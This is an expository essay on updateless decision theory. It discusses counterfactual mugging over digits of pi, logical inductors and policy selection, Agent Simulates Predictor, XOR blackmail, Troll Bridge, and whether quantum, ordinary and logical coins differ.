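Suppose that Dr. Evil surrenders, and the PDF then tells him that he was on the moon all along. He has lost 10. If he really couldn't tell which copy he was, he has no more reason for regret than a homeowner who bought fire insurance and never had a fire. If he did know and left it out of K, he wasted 10 by his own selfish standards, but he also spared Dup a loss of 100, which most people would consider worth it. Whether his policy was foolish therefore depends on whether he minds giving up 10 to spare Dup that loss.

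His surrender is harder to defend if the PDF made Dup only because it expected him to give in. He then loses 10 to protect Dup from a danger that wouldn't have existed if his policy had been to resist. Even a Dr. Evil who wanted only to prevent suffering would therefore resist.

Dup might disagree, since the PDF promised to treat him well if he surrendered, and he would never have lived if the policy had been to resist. If Dr. Evil cares about both of them equally and values Dup's life at more than 10, surrendering is the better policy. A selfish Dup has to decide how bad it would have been for him never to exist, and Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness differ on that question.

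## A bet on a digit of pi: forgetting a calculation

If you lose Omega's coin toss, you can still describe a consistent world in which you won. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so that you no longer can. Omega tells you it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks you for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid if it was even.

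Decision theorists call a digit used in this way a logical coin. If K treats odd and even as equally likely, paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the ordinary coin. But the ordinary coin could have landed heads, whereas the 10,000th digit follows from the definition of pi, so supposing that it is odd leads to a contradiction, just as supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 does.

The agent therefore needs a K that gives something impossible a probability of one half. Omega must also reason about something impossible, because when the digit is odd it has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Ordinary logic can't settle this. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Omega could prove both that she would have paid and that she would have refused.

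### How Omega might put the question

Nesov's solution is to treat the agent as a program. The 10,001st digit, for example, is 5. Suppose your program has a routine that calculates the digit, and that it pays if the result is even. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the routine would return 5, and Omega would never see what you would do if the digit were even. So Omega replaces the routine with the answer "even". The altered program pays, and you get your $10,000. Omega has not contradicted itself, because the altered program is well defined, though it is a different program from yours.

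A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if the question were about the number 0 or 1, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 1 were even. Nesov replied that knowledge of a distant digit enters a program at one place, while the knowledge that 1 is odd is spread throughout it. He thought removing the latter would be harder but not fundamentally different.

He also suggested treating the position of the digit as the random element. Omega might have asked about the 10,001st digit instead of the 10,000th, and roughly half the known digits are odd. The game is then an ordinary coin toss again, and the alternative outcome involves no contradiction. But this works only if Omega chose the position fairly. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter imagined an Omega who would have paid if the second prime number were 4. If Omega deliberately picks complicated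 false statements and offers prizes only on those, you should never pay, even when you can't tell that a statement is false. If it is equally likely to pick a true one, paying may be part of a good policy even when the statement looks absurd.

### The program you would write today

The best argument for paying comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about an AI that has to write its own successor. The successor will play Omega's game with the millionth digit of pi, and the AI will keep the proceeds. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. Deciding whether the successor pays when Omega asks amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a successor that pays. The successor is supposed to pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4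 by the time Omega asks.

The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling", but it covers only calculations that the successor's author could not do. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that had already worked out the answer would never have committed itself to pay. The successor should pay over calculations its author could not do, however easy it finds them, but the argument gives no agent a reason to pay over 2 + 2 = 4 itself.

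The successor should still use the digit in some decisions. Suppose someone offers it a straight bet in which it stakes $1 and gets $3 back if the digit is odd. Accepting without calculating the digit is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or $0.50. Calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth ½ × $2, or $1. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report on a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets this as a test. An agent following the right theory should pay Omega over a digit of pi, but calculate the digit for a straight bet.

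The workshop's first workable method failed the test because it accepted straight bets without taking the digit into account. The participants fixed this with Wei Dai's idea that the agent should choose which program to run next, instead of choosing an action. A program can calculate the digit and then use the answer for one purpose but not another, much as a driver's policy can depend on a road sign.

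The participants found it harder to say what the author's K should look like. In one attempt, they built theories by adding axioms one at a time, and rejected a theory only if it led to a contradiction by a short proof. This construction could get stuck, because sometimes adding either an axiom or its negation led to such a contradiction. They ended up drawing valid proofs at random, with odds that depended on the proof's length, from theories such as "arithmetic, plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even". That gives the agent probabilities, but someone still has to decide which theories to include and how much weight to give each.

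### Choosing early and acting late

A logical inductor supplies such probabilities without anyone picking the impossible theories by hand. It works like a market in which simulated traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Traders that detect patterns make money and gain influence, so the prices become more accurate as the market runs. Before the market has computed a digit of pi, the price of "this digit is odd" should be about 50 cents.

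Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds an agent on this. Let P*ₙ* be the market's prices at stage *n*, the latest stage the agent has time to reach. Let *f*(*n*) be a much earlier stage, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent first runs the market to stage *f*(*n*) and uses the prices there to compare policies. Each policy is a program that takes the later prices as its input and returns an action. The agent then runs the market on to stage *n* and feeds the result to the policy it chose:

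π* = the policy π with the highest E[U | π], judged at stage *f*(*n*)

action = π*(P*ₙ*)

This is the updateless rule with K set to the early prices and the later prices included in *i*, the information the agent acts on. One complication is that the agent sometimes picks a policy at random, so that the market can learn what happens under policies the agent would otherwise never try. Another is that the number *n* may be too large for the early traders to have dealt with, so the agent looks for the policy that does best over all the problems that lead back to the same early stage. It looks up the details of the actual problem later, when it carries out the policy.

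In Omega's game, the agent comes to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market to predict at stage *f*(*n*). The early prices reflect uncertainty about the digit, so paying looks like a good gamble, and the agent no longer uses the later prices to choose its policy. In a straight bet, the same early prices favour a policy of waiting for the later prices before betting.

If the market can settle the digit by stage *f*(*n*), the agent refuses. Demski's answer is to pick a slower-growing *f*. Suppose that *n* is a trillion and that the market settles the digit at stage 1,000. If *f* is the square root, the agent chooses its policy at stage 1,000,000, when it already knows the digit, so it refuses. If *f* is the logarithm to base 10, it chooses at stage 12 and pays. But it then also chooses its policy for everything else at stage 12, when the market has hardly begun to trade. Demski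 sees a real trade-off here, since an agent that wants to pay over easier digits must "accept crazier possibilities". He calls the approach "a dirty trick", because it works only if someone has chosen *f* well, and it gives no guidance on how to do so.

Readers suggested ways around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski replied that the market's first prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed an extra stage at *f*(*f*(*n*)), where the agent would choose how to use the prices at *f*(*n*), which would then determine how to use the prices at *n*. Martín Soto, who wrote a 2023 draft report on logically updateless decisions, answered that extra stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing, but leave more of the decision to a very early stage,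 when the agent knows very little. In his view, no choice of *f* is neutral, just as no choice of K is. He argued that an agent can know exactly which information it wants to act on only if it has already thought it all through or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

Soto's argument rules out a method guaranteed to work for every agent in every environment, but an *f* could still do well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Soto and Demski both think the search for one should start from human intuitions about what to be updateless about.

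### A number that may be prime

The exact choice of *f* matters less for a digit of pi than for some other mathematical questions. The chance of odd stays near one half until the agent does the calculation, so using any stage before that leads to the same decision. With other questions, the agent can get evidence about the answer gradually. *Two Types of Updatelessness* mentions a game that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many of the usual shortcuts for recognising primes the agent should take into account.

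Suppose Omega picks a random number N near 10¹⁰⁰. If N is prime, you get $10,000, provided that you would have paid $100 if it weren't. You should pay if K gives "N is prime" a probability above 1/101 (0.99 per cent). By the prime number theorem, about one in 230 numbers of this size is prime (ln(10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 230). Half of all numbers are odd, so knowing that N is odd doubles its chance of being prime. Two thirds of odd numbers are not multiples of 3, so also knowing that N is not a multiple of 3 multiplies the chance by 1.5.

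| What K contains about N | Chance that N is prime | Value of a policy of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.43% | −$56 | Refuse |
| Its size, and that it is odd | 0.87% | −$12 | Refuse |
| Its size, and that neither 2 nor 3 divides it | 1.3% | +$32 | Pay |
| That it is composite | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

You can tell whether N is odd from its last digit, and whether it is divisible by 3 by adding up its digits. A minute of this arithmetic changes the advice from refusing to paying, and a moment on a computer changes it back to refusing. An agent that chooses its policy a little too early turns down a gamble with an average profit of $32, while one that chooses too late turns it down because it knows it has lost.

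The hint about the coin suggested that she could choose among the rows by keeping whatever stays the same in the alternative that Omega imagines. If N had been prime, it would still have been odd and 3 would still not have divided it, so she can keep both facts, which favours the third row. But suppose she then tries 7 and finds that it divides N. If N had been prime, that result would have been different, and so would the result of every other calculation that reveals the factor, such as multiplying the quotient by 7 to check.

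She can't keep the tests that N passes and drop the ones it fails, because then each test could raise her estimate of the chance that N is prime but none could lower it. She could decide beforehand to count only the tests for 2 and 3. That would be consistent, but it would be hard to say why she should stop there rather than at 5 or 101.

### Instructions for a cleverer self

Even with *f* settled, the early self has an awkward job. Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) compares it to that of a limited agent who designs a more powerful one and wants it to do her bidding. (In most applications, he adds, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.)

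In the usual models of empirical forgetting, the agent makes new observations but never gets better at reasoning. *Embedded Agency* illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any sequence of button presses. He can therefore write out a complete policy before he starts, and his later selves only have to look up the entry for what they see on the screen.

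An agent that learns mathematics can't do this. A policy that covered every combination of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Most of those combinations may be impossible, but the early self can't tell which ones. Instead, she has to choose a program for her later self to run, and she can't foresee what it will do. Garrabrant concludes that a stable agent needs one centre of control, which is simple enough for the early self to understand and which the much more capable later self still serves.

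Demski's agent avoids part of this difficulty, because a short program can use a great deal of later knowledge. "Take the action with the highest expected value at stage *n*" is only one line, and the market supplies nearly everything else it needs. But an agent that follows this instruction refuses to pay Omega, so the early self has to add exceptions for situations she barely understands. If she writes an exception for "anyone who asks for money because of a digit of pi", it won't cover the same game in a form she would not have recognised, with no pi and no request for money, which her later self may meet. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges a related weakness: the agent is locked into the policy it chose early, when ideally it could keep thinking about which policy to use.

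### Too weak to know that the coin is hard

The early self can treat a digit of pi as a coin flip only if it believes that nobody will learn the digit too soon. In the thread under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter used agents that search for proofs to show how hard it can be to establish this.

The agent in this model can find only short proofs. Omega can find medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Settling whether the coin is true takes a long proof. If the coin is true, a paying agent loses $100. If it is false, Omega pays $10,000 whenever it finds a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays". For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would receive if the coin is true and if it is false. It adds the two amounts and picks the action with the highest total.

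There is a short proof that paying brings −$100 on one side of the coin and $10,000 on the other, for a total of $9,900. The agent could find a better total for refusing only if Omega would reward it anyway, which requires a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, Omega also has a medium proof that it refuses. Together, these would give a medium proof that the coin is false, and no such proof exists in the model. So the agent pays.

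This is less of a success than it looks, because the agent doesn't know that the coin is hard. We know it because we set up the model. The agent can't rule out that a medium proof shows the coin to be false. In that case "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would hold trivially, as any statement "if A, then B" does when A is false, and Omega would reward even an agent that refuses. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short ones. It has a figure of $9,900 for paying and none for refusing, and it pays because it can't complete the comparison. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to work out the coin is certainly too weak to prove that the coin is hard.

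The reply was that an agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof. It can guess from experience, or from the assumptions behind modern cryptography, that a certain kind of question is hard, and allow for any doubt. Suppose it assigns probability *e* to the coin being easy for Omega. Paying is still worth $4,950, while refusing is worth ½ × *e* × $10,000, since Omega rewards everybody if the winning coin is easy. The agent should pay if *e* is below 99 per cent. With a prize of $2 and a price of $1, it should pay only if *e* is below 50 per cent.

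So the commenter had found a serious flaw in agents that rely on proof, but a logical inductor can largely avoid it. The commenter accepted that this might be right, in which case the agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor and then let it take over. This is policy selection again, and the next reply raised the familiar worry that a successor chosen so early could be terrible.

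### Is there another mathematics to consult?

Nesov's Omega replaces one routine in the agent's program. A passage from Soto's draft, included in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, explains why this may not be enough. Omega can find out what someone would do if an ordinary coin had landed differently by giving her a false report and watching what she does. If the report is about a digit of pi, she can check it in her head, notice that it is false, and conclude that she is in one of Omega's simulations. Omega would therefore have to falsify her calculation too, and there is no principled way to identify which part of her thinking is that calculation.

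An agent can profit from this by calculating the digit every time and paying only when her answer contradicts what Omega told her. If Omega told the truth, the digit is even and the money is real, so she refuses to pay. If Omega lied, she must be in a simulation, where paying costs her nothing and earns the prize in the real world.

| Policy | Omega falsifies only its report | Omega also falsifies her calculation |
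|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate, and pay only on a contradiction | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the left-hand column she collects every prize and never pays. In the right-hand column the simulated calculation agrees with Omega's report, so she refuses and gets nothing. If she thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that Omega can falsify her calculation, she should pay.

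That chance is hard to estimate, because she may reach the digit by many routes. Someone who doubted the objection in Soto's draft pointed out that some part of a computation must be computing the parity, but in a logical inductor thousands of parts may be doing so. Some traders use well-known formulas for pi, and others use formulas that nobody has discovered yet. Some work in encrypted form, and some check themselves and report an error if anything has changed. To deceive them all, Omega has to falsify the facts each method depends on, then the facts connected with those, until it has falsified all of mathematics and nothing is left that would count as the same agent facing a different digit.

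Omega could stop earlier and alter only the obvious calculations, but it would then treat agents differently for no good reason. Suppose two agents hold the same beliefs and both pay only if they notice a contradiction. One calculates pi by a standard formula, which Omega alters, and the other by an obscure method, which Omega misses. In the simulation, only the second notices a contradiction and pays, so only the second gets the prize, even though the two would have behaved identically in every situation that could really arise.

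A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* reported a suggestion that Omega could use the length of proofs to settle such questions. If "the digit is even, so she pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so she refuses", Omega should conclude that she would pay. The first proof would follow her reasoning, while the second would have to calculate the digit and derive a contradiction. But short proofs can also mislead. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a proof that starts from an agent's action and reasons back to the success of the search that caused it. The logic is valid, but it runs from effect to cause, and reasoning about what would have happened is supposed to run from cause to effect. When people reason about ordinary causes, they can cut the link between an event and its causes before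 they imagine it changed, but there is no good equivalent yet for mathematics.

Another approach gives the agent no axioms at all. It uses a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor without any information about which mathematical statements are true. Such an agent could choose its policy while it was still unsure which axioms hold, and let the policy use whatever it deduced later. But it would still know the digits of pi, because the inductor gives higher probability to patterns with short descriptions, and a short program can generate every digit of pi. A sequence that matches pi up to some arbitrary point in the first million digits and then departs from it needs about 20 extra bits to specify where the departure comes. As a rough guide, each bit halves the probability, so the departure gets odds of around one in a million. Once a powerful inductor has seen enough of the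 opening digits, it is nearly certain of the distant ones. Omega's game requires the agent to be unsure how a calculation comes out, which being unsure about the axioms doesn't ensure.

The game doesn't need alternative mathematics if Omega makes its prediction early. Suppose that nobody can yet calculate a certain digit of pi, though everyone will be able to later. Omega estimates how likely you are to pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd, and promises to pay you $10 with that probability if it turns out to be even. Later you calculate the digit and, if it is odd, choose whether to pay the $1. Before the digit is known, a reliable payer expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $1, or $4.50, and a reliable refuser expects nothing. Omega doesn't have to simulate an impossible world, because it predicts your choice before it knows whether the digit is odd or even.

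The objections to alternative mathematics are therefore good objections to one kind of Omega, but they don't rule out logical forgetting. An agent that wants the $4.50 still has to choose its policy from a state in which the digit is undecided, so it has to choose *f*.

Some people would rather give up the $4.50. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed being updateless about observations while always acting on one's latest calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It does badly in games with logical coins, but the commenter doubted that these are common. The commenter also thought that an agent who saw one coming could bind itself some other way, such as by building another agent. Soto replied that bargaining could produce equivalent situations, and that the agent would have to decide how to bind itself before it had thought much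 about anything.

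## A predictor you can outthink: when knowing the answer costs you the prize

An agent that forgets its observations but always acts on its latest calculations can lose out even in problems that don't involve a bet on a digit of pi. The standard example is Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher raised as a challenge to updateless decision theory. It is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind.

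Predictors in these stories are usually much cleverer than the agent, but Drescher's has less computing power than she does. He can't simulate her in detail, so he relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions and how much she can compute. She can simulate him completely, so before she chooses, she can work out what he did.

Suppose she does the calculation. If she finds that the box is full, taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she finds that it is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing, so she takes both either way. The predictor can't follow her calculation, but he knows that she will do it and then take both boxes whatever the result. He therefore leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000. Someone who couldn't do the calculation and trusted the predictor to be right could have got $1,000,000.

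Forgetting observations doesn't help her, because she hasn't made any that matter. His prediction follows from his program, which she knew all along. If K contains everything that follows from that program, then K fixes whether the box is full or empty, whichever policy she considers, and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. This is the same toothlessness as in the hitchhiker's case, except that it comes from including the result of a calculation in K rather than the hitchhiker's arrival.

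A slower predictor can predict a faster agent. As Demski explains, people first modelled the problem with agents that search for proofs, giving the agent more time and the predictor stronger axioms. The stronger axioms let the predictor prove what the agent will do without retracing all its steps. Logical inductors can be compared by running time alone, because one that runs long enough also learns to trust the stronger axioms. The predictor may misjudge the agent at first, but if the agent settles into always taking one box or always taking both, the predictor eventually learns to expect it.

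### Choosing before the predictor looks

Policy selection gets her the million if three things happen in the right order. She chooses her policy at stage *f*(*n*), the predictor makes his forecast at a later stage *g*(*n*), and she acts at stage *n*, the latest of all:

*f*(*n*) < *g*(*n*) < *n*.

Suppose *n* is a trillion and the predictor stops at stage 1,000. If *f* is the logarithm to base 10, she chooses her policy at stage 12. She doesn't yet know what he will predict, but he can repeat her first 12 stages and see which policy she picked. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is therefore worth $1,000,000, and one of taking both is worth $1,000. By stage one trillion she knows the box is full, and she still leaves the $1,000 because that is her policy. If *f* were the square root, she would choose at stage 1,000,000, long after the predictor had stopped. She would already know what he had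 done, so leaving the $1,000 would look like a waste.

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses his forecast to decide how much to put in the box. If he fills it whenever he is at least 95 per cent sure that she will leave the $1,000, she could leave it 96 per cent of the time and expect $1,000,040. If he instead puts in an amount proportional to his confidence, each percentage point she adds to her chance of leaving the $1,000 gains her $10,000 and costs her $10, so she should always leave it.

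She can still simulate him and use the result elsewhere, for example to win a bet on what is in the box. Demski warned against sorting knowledge into facts to ignore and facts to update on, because an agent can ask more generally how it wants its action to depend on each piece of information.

The method is less reassuring when the predictor also has something to gain, because two agents can't each choose a policy before the other does. Demski expects the outcome to shift dramatically if two policy-selecting agents use different *f*, and he didn't know what game theory between them would look like. This is the same problem as Kokotajlo's race to commit, except that the agents compete to commit at an earlier stage of calculation rather than at an earlier time.

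A further variant shows that a slow *f* can fail even against a single predictor. An agent's creator reads its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it doesn't yet know whether it exists when it chooses its policy, it will choose to plant. But its designers might reasonably give it sense data, or axioms about itself, from which it can infer that it exists. If it can infer this from the first stage, it will choose its policy too late even with the slowest *f*.

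### Who collects the gain

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) uses Agent Simulates Predictor as its example of an all-upside case. The agent with the two boxes collects the gain herself, and if the predictor is reliable, the size of the gain doesn't depend on her prior. In counterfactual mugging, a mixed-upside case, the gain goes to other possible selves. A later comment under the post describes all-upside cases as "updatelessness without uncertainty", since the agent has no trade-offs to make and only has to recognise the better strategy.

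An even clearer example is XOR blackmail, which Demski's post also covers. A predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck your house. He writes to ask for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or you will pay when you get the letter. Once you have read the letter, paying looks like good news because it means your house is fine. But if *d* is the chance of disaster, a policy of paying costs you (1 − *d*) × $1,000 on average, and your house is no safer. Refusing is better for every *d* below 1, so you don't need to agree on a prior.

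The division cuts across the three kinds of forgetting:

| What the agent leaves out of K | Gain in her own situation | Gain in situations she has ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| An observation | Ignoring the blackmail letter | Paying Omega after tails |
| Her place | Keeping to the plan at a motorway exit | Saying "nay" as one of the ten deciders |
| A calculation | Leaving the $1,000 | Paying Omega over a digit of pi |

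Dr. Evil's case fits neither column. If he knows he is on the moon but surrenders anyway, the gain goes to Dup, who is just as real.

The earlier objection that *both* types benefit other possible selves has some force here. An agent who has calculated that the box is full gives up $1,000 by leaving the small box, just as Omega's victim gives up $100. But she can reply, as Omega's victim can't, that she would never have found a full box if she were someone who takes both.

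But this answer relies on the predictor being right. If he is right only nine times in ten, one in ten of the agents who leave the $1,000 will calculate that the opaque box is empty, take it alone as their policy requires, and go home with nothing. They give up $1,000 because the same policy wins the million for the selves who found the box full. Leaving the $1,000 is still much the better policy, since it yields $900,000 on average, against $101,000 for taking both boxes, and it remains better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. But it is now a gamble, though one that people with very different priors would accept. Resisting threats also becomes a gamble once some threateners are stubborn. The difference between the two types is therefore partly one of degree, and it depends on how often the other party makes mistakes.

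*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests that agents may need a separate mechanism for each type, with firm guarantees for the all-upside cases and something weaker for the rest. One earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled only the all-upside cases. Policy selection handles both, but its *f* has to suit both. The post's author later said they still used the distinction but had got no significant results from it.

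### The troll and the bridge

Demski also describes a problem in which choosing a policy earlier only postpones the failure. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying on its own side. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses as one of the random trials that policy selection uses for learning, but the agent is safe if it crosses because it expects crossing to be good.

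An agent that starts out afraid of the bridge will cross only at random, and every explosion will confirm its fear. That agent was unlucky in its starting beliefs. The more disturbing claim, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, is that even an agent with good starting beliefs will eventually stop crossing.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X itself. Let X be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The agent can then reason as follows:

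1. Suppose that I had a proof of X when I chose my policy. I would value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so I would choose to stay.
2. If I crossed anyway, it could only be a random trial.
3. The troll blows up the bridge on random trials, so X would be true.
4. Therefore, if X has a proof, X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove X.

From then on the agent has a proof of X, so it refuses to cross. It now crosses only at random, and all of those crossings end in explosions.

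A slower *f* doesn't prevent this. Suppose the proof turns up at stage 40. If *f* is the logarithm to base 10, the agent crosses safely until *n* reaches 10⁴⁰, and then it stops crossing. With a digit of pi, the agent can stay ignorant because each new game can use a harder digit, but a single proof covers every later bridge. To keep the proof out of K forever, *f* would have to stop growing, and then the agent would never get any better at choosing policies.

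Demski presented this as a sketch that he had not checked in detail, though he was "fairly sure" of the conclusion. His later *Troll Bridge* gives a fuller account with other versions of the problem. In one, the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities and gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because it is certain the bridge will explode if it crosses.

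A commenter thought the reasoning sane, since an agent that crosses only because of an unsound proof should expect to blow up. The reply compared the agent to a chess player considering a strange move, who has to work out where it leads. If she tells herself that she would play it only if she had gone mad, and would therefore go on to lose, she may reject a move that looks mad only because she rejects it. That reply is good for an agent that can weigh risks but weaker for one that acts only on what it can prove, since *Troll Bridge* concedes that such an agent can't prove its own logic sound and so has an understandable reason not to cross.

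*Musings on Exploration* questions whether the problem counts against any particular theory, because something like it plausibly affects almost every agent one could design. A troll who punishes experiments can stop a simple trial-and-error learner from finding out that a bridge is safe, though the learner will still cross if it starts out confident enough. Eisenstat's argument, however, applies whatever the agent's starting beliefs.

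### Ways across

The weak point is step 1, which assumes that an agent with a proof of X would believe X. The researcher Paul Christiano asked early on what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears, the trader would lose everything, but he agreed that someone should check. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) called the original proof "rather sketchy" and reported that, after further discussion with Christiano, the bridge might be passable.

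In a standard logical inductor, anyone who bets on X once it has been proved is sure to profit. Traders can bet so heavily that the agent comes to believe X. One variant limits how many bets a trader can make, so its prices may fail to follow the proof. The agent could then have a proof of X and cross anyway, in which case Step 1 fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) finds this kind of escape "worryingly unprincipled". The agent gets across only because it passes up some easy money, and making it better at using proofs will make it worse at crossing bridges. The essay proposes instead that the agent keep two estimates of what crossing is worth. The agent would get the first by treating "I cross" as a new fact and seeing what follows. It would base the second on what it thinks crossing would cause, and would act on that one. The two estimates would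 agree in real situations but could differ in an imagined one. An agent that imagined having a proof of X could then still expect to cross safely, so it could no longer complete the argument for X.

When the essay was written, its author had not yet constructed such an agent. The essay also says that none of its proposals deals with counterfactual mugging. An agent that could cross the bridge this way would therefore still have to decide how early to choose its policy when Omega asks about a digit of pi.

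## A photon and a calculator: facts that fit more than one kind

Each case so far has clearly been of one kind. Omega's coin toss was an observation, the driver's exit was a location, and the digit of pi was a calculation. An agent that wants a different rule for each kind has to be able to tell which kind a fact is, but some facts fit two kinds or all three.

In 2014 Scott Garrabrant compared two events. In one, you fire a photon at a half-silvered mirror, which either reflects it or lets it through, each with probability 1/2. In the other, someone works out whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. You would probably assign a probability of 1/2 in both cases. But on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the photon bounces back in one branch of the world and goes through in another, and each branch has its own version of you. You are then unsure which branch you are in, much as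 Dr. Evil was unsure which room he was in. The digit of pi is the same in every branch, and you just don't know what it is.

*Notes on can you control the past* implies that the photon raises a question about your location only after the two versions of you have made different observations. Until then, they aren't two people, so there is no fact about which of them you are. A mugging meets this condition, because Omega tells you the result before it asks for money.

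### One mugging, three coins

Suppose Omega runs its usual game with a photon, an ordinary coin or a digit of pi. Beforehand, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in all three versions. But once you have lost, the versions differ in who would collect the $10,000.

| What decides the game | Who would collect the prize | Does that person exist? | Could that person have existed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photon | Your counterpart in the other branch | Yes | Yes |
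| An ordinary coin | You, if it had landed heads | No | Yes |
| A digit of pi | You, if it had been odd | No | No |

(The middle row relies on Nesov's stipulation that the coin lands tails in practically every parallel universe.)

You can pay in the photon case without forgetting anything. If you care as much about your counterpart as about yourself, it is worth giving up $100 so that she gets $10,000, even if K includes the photon's path. If you care only about your own branch, you will refuse, just as a selfish Dr. Evil resists once he knows he is on the moon.

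Someone who pays for this reason has to take a view on physics. If *m* is her probability that the other branch exists, she should pay when *m* × $10,000 is more than $100, so even a firm sceptic about many worlds might pay. But if the prize is $2 and the price is $1, she should pay only when *m* is above one half. Two people who disagree only about the foundations of quantum mechanics could then give Omega different answers.

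Concern for real people gives her no reason to pay when the coin is an ordinary one. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* models the game as two programs. In the first, the agent decides whether to pay $10. In the second, the predictor decides whether to pay her $100, depending on what she does in the first. The agent adds up the money from both, so she pays and comes out $90 ahead. But the model makes her care about both programs "by fiat", and someone who refuses to pay would dispute that she should.

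One defender of paying has suggested another way to find a real beneficiary. As in Newcomb's problem, you may be a simulation that Omega is running, in which case paying costs you nothing and earns $10,000 for someone who really exists. If you care about that person as much as yourself, you should pay whenever you think the chance that you are a simulation is above 1/101. The argument also applies to the digit, provided that Omega can simulate someone who gets the sum wrong without noticing. But your reason for paying is now that you don't know whether you are the simulation or the real person, which is uncertainty about your location rather than about the coin or the digit.

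Your decision should depend on which coin Omega used if you pay out of concern for whoever gets the prize, but not if you pay because you would have bound yourself to pay. In the second case, you gave all three coins the same odds beforehand, and the rest of the calculation is identical. Garrabrant would pay whether Omega used the photon or the digit, though he thinks someone could change the game so that the difference mattered.

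His example of a doomsday device that destroys the Earth if a coin lands heads and does nothing if it lands tails suggests how. He would rather the device used a photon than a digit, because with a photon the Earth would survive in half the branches, whereas a digit could destroy it in all of them. To him, losing the Earth in every branch is much more than twice as bad as losing it in half of them. A reader pointed out that this preference requires only that value isn't proportional to the number of surviving worlds.

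The same preference could affect a mugging with larger stakes. Suppose Omega asks to destroy the Earth if you lose, and would have created three more planets like it if you had won. If a photon decides the outcome, a policy of agreeing leaves one branch empty and another with four inhabited planets, but if a digit decides it, either every branch has four or every branch has none. Someone who dreads there being nobody left anywhere could reasonably agree to the photon version and refuse the digit version. She would also refuse if Omega used an ordinary coin that lands the same way in every branch.

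Garrabrant also mentions the view that the kind of coin affects what Sleeping Beauty should believe. With a photon, all three possible wakings happen in some branch, and only one of them follows heads, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3. With a digit, only one of the two outcomes is consistent, and she wakes up whichever it is, so she should give heads a probability of 1/2. A reader objected that the difference disappears if each experiment uses a different digit. About two thirds of all wakings then follow tails, as they do with photons.

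### What kind of thing is an ordinary coin?

An ordinary coin toss is the standard example of a fact learned by observation, but it could also be classed as a fact about mathematics or location. In the thread under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one commenter argued that a quantum coin guarantees that Omega hasn't influenced the result, which a digit of pi doesn't. Someone replied by asking what the commenter would say in a deterministic universe where nobody had heard of quantum physics. People there would still see apparently random noise. If they knew exactly how a coin left the thumb, they could calculate how it would land, so the result would be the answer to a calculation that nobody had time to do. And if many worlds is true and tiny quantum differences can change how the coin lands, then seeing the result tells you which branch you are in, as it does with the photon.

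How someone learns a fact doesn't settle its kind either. One of Garrabrant's readers learned a mathematical fact by looking it up. He found that the trillionth digit of pi was 2, and gave a probability of only 0.05 that it was odd, to allow for the chance that he was confused. Another commenter imagined the reverse, a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. You can find out what is in the safe by thinking, though its contents could have been anything.

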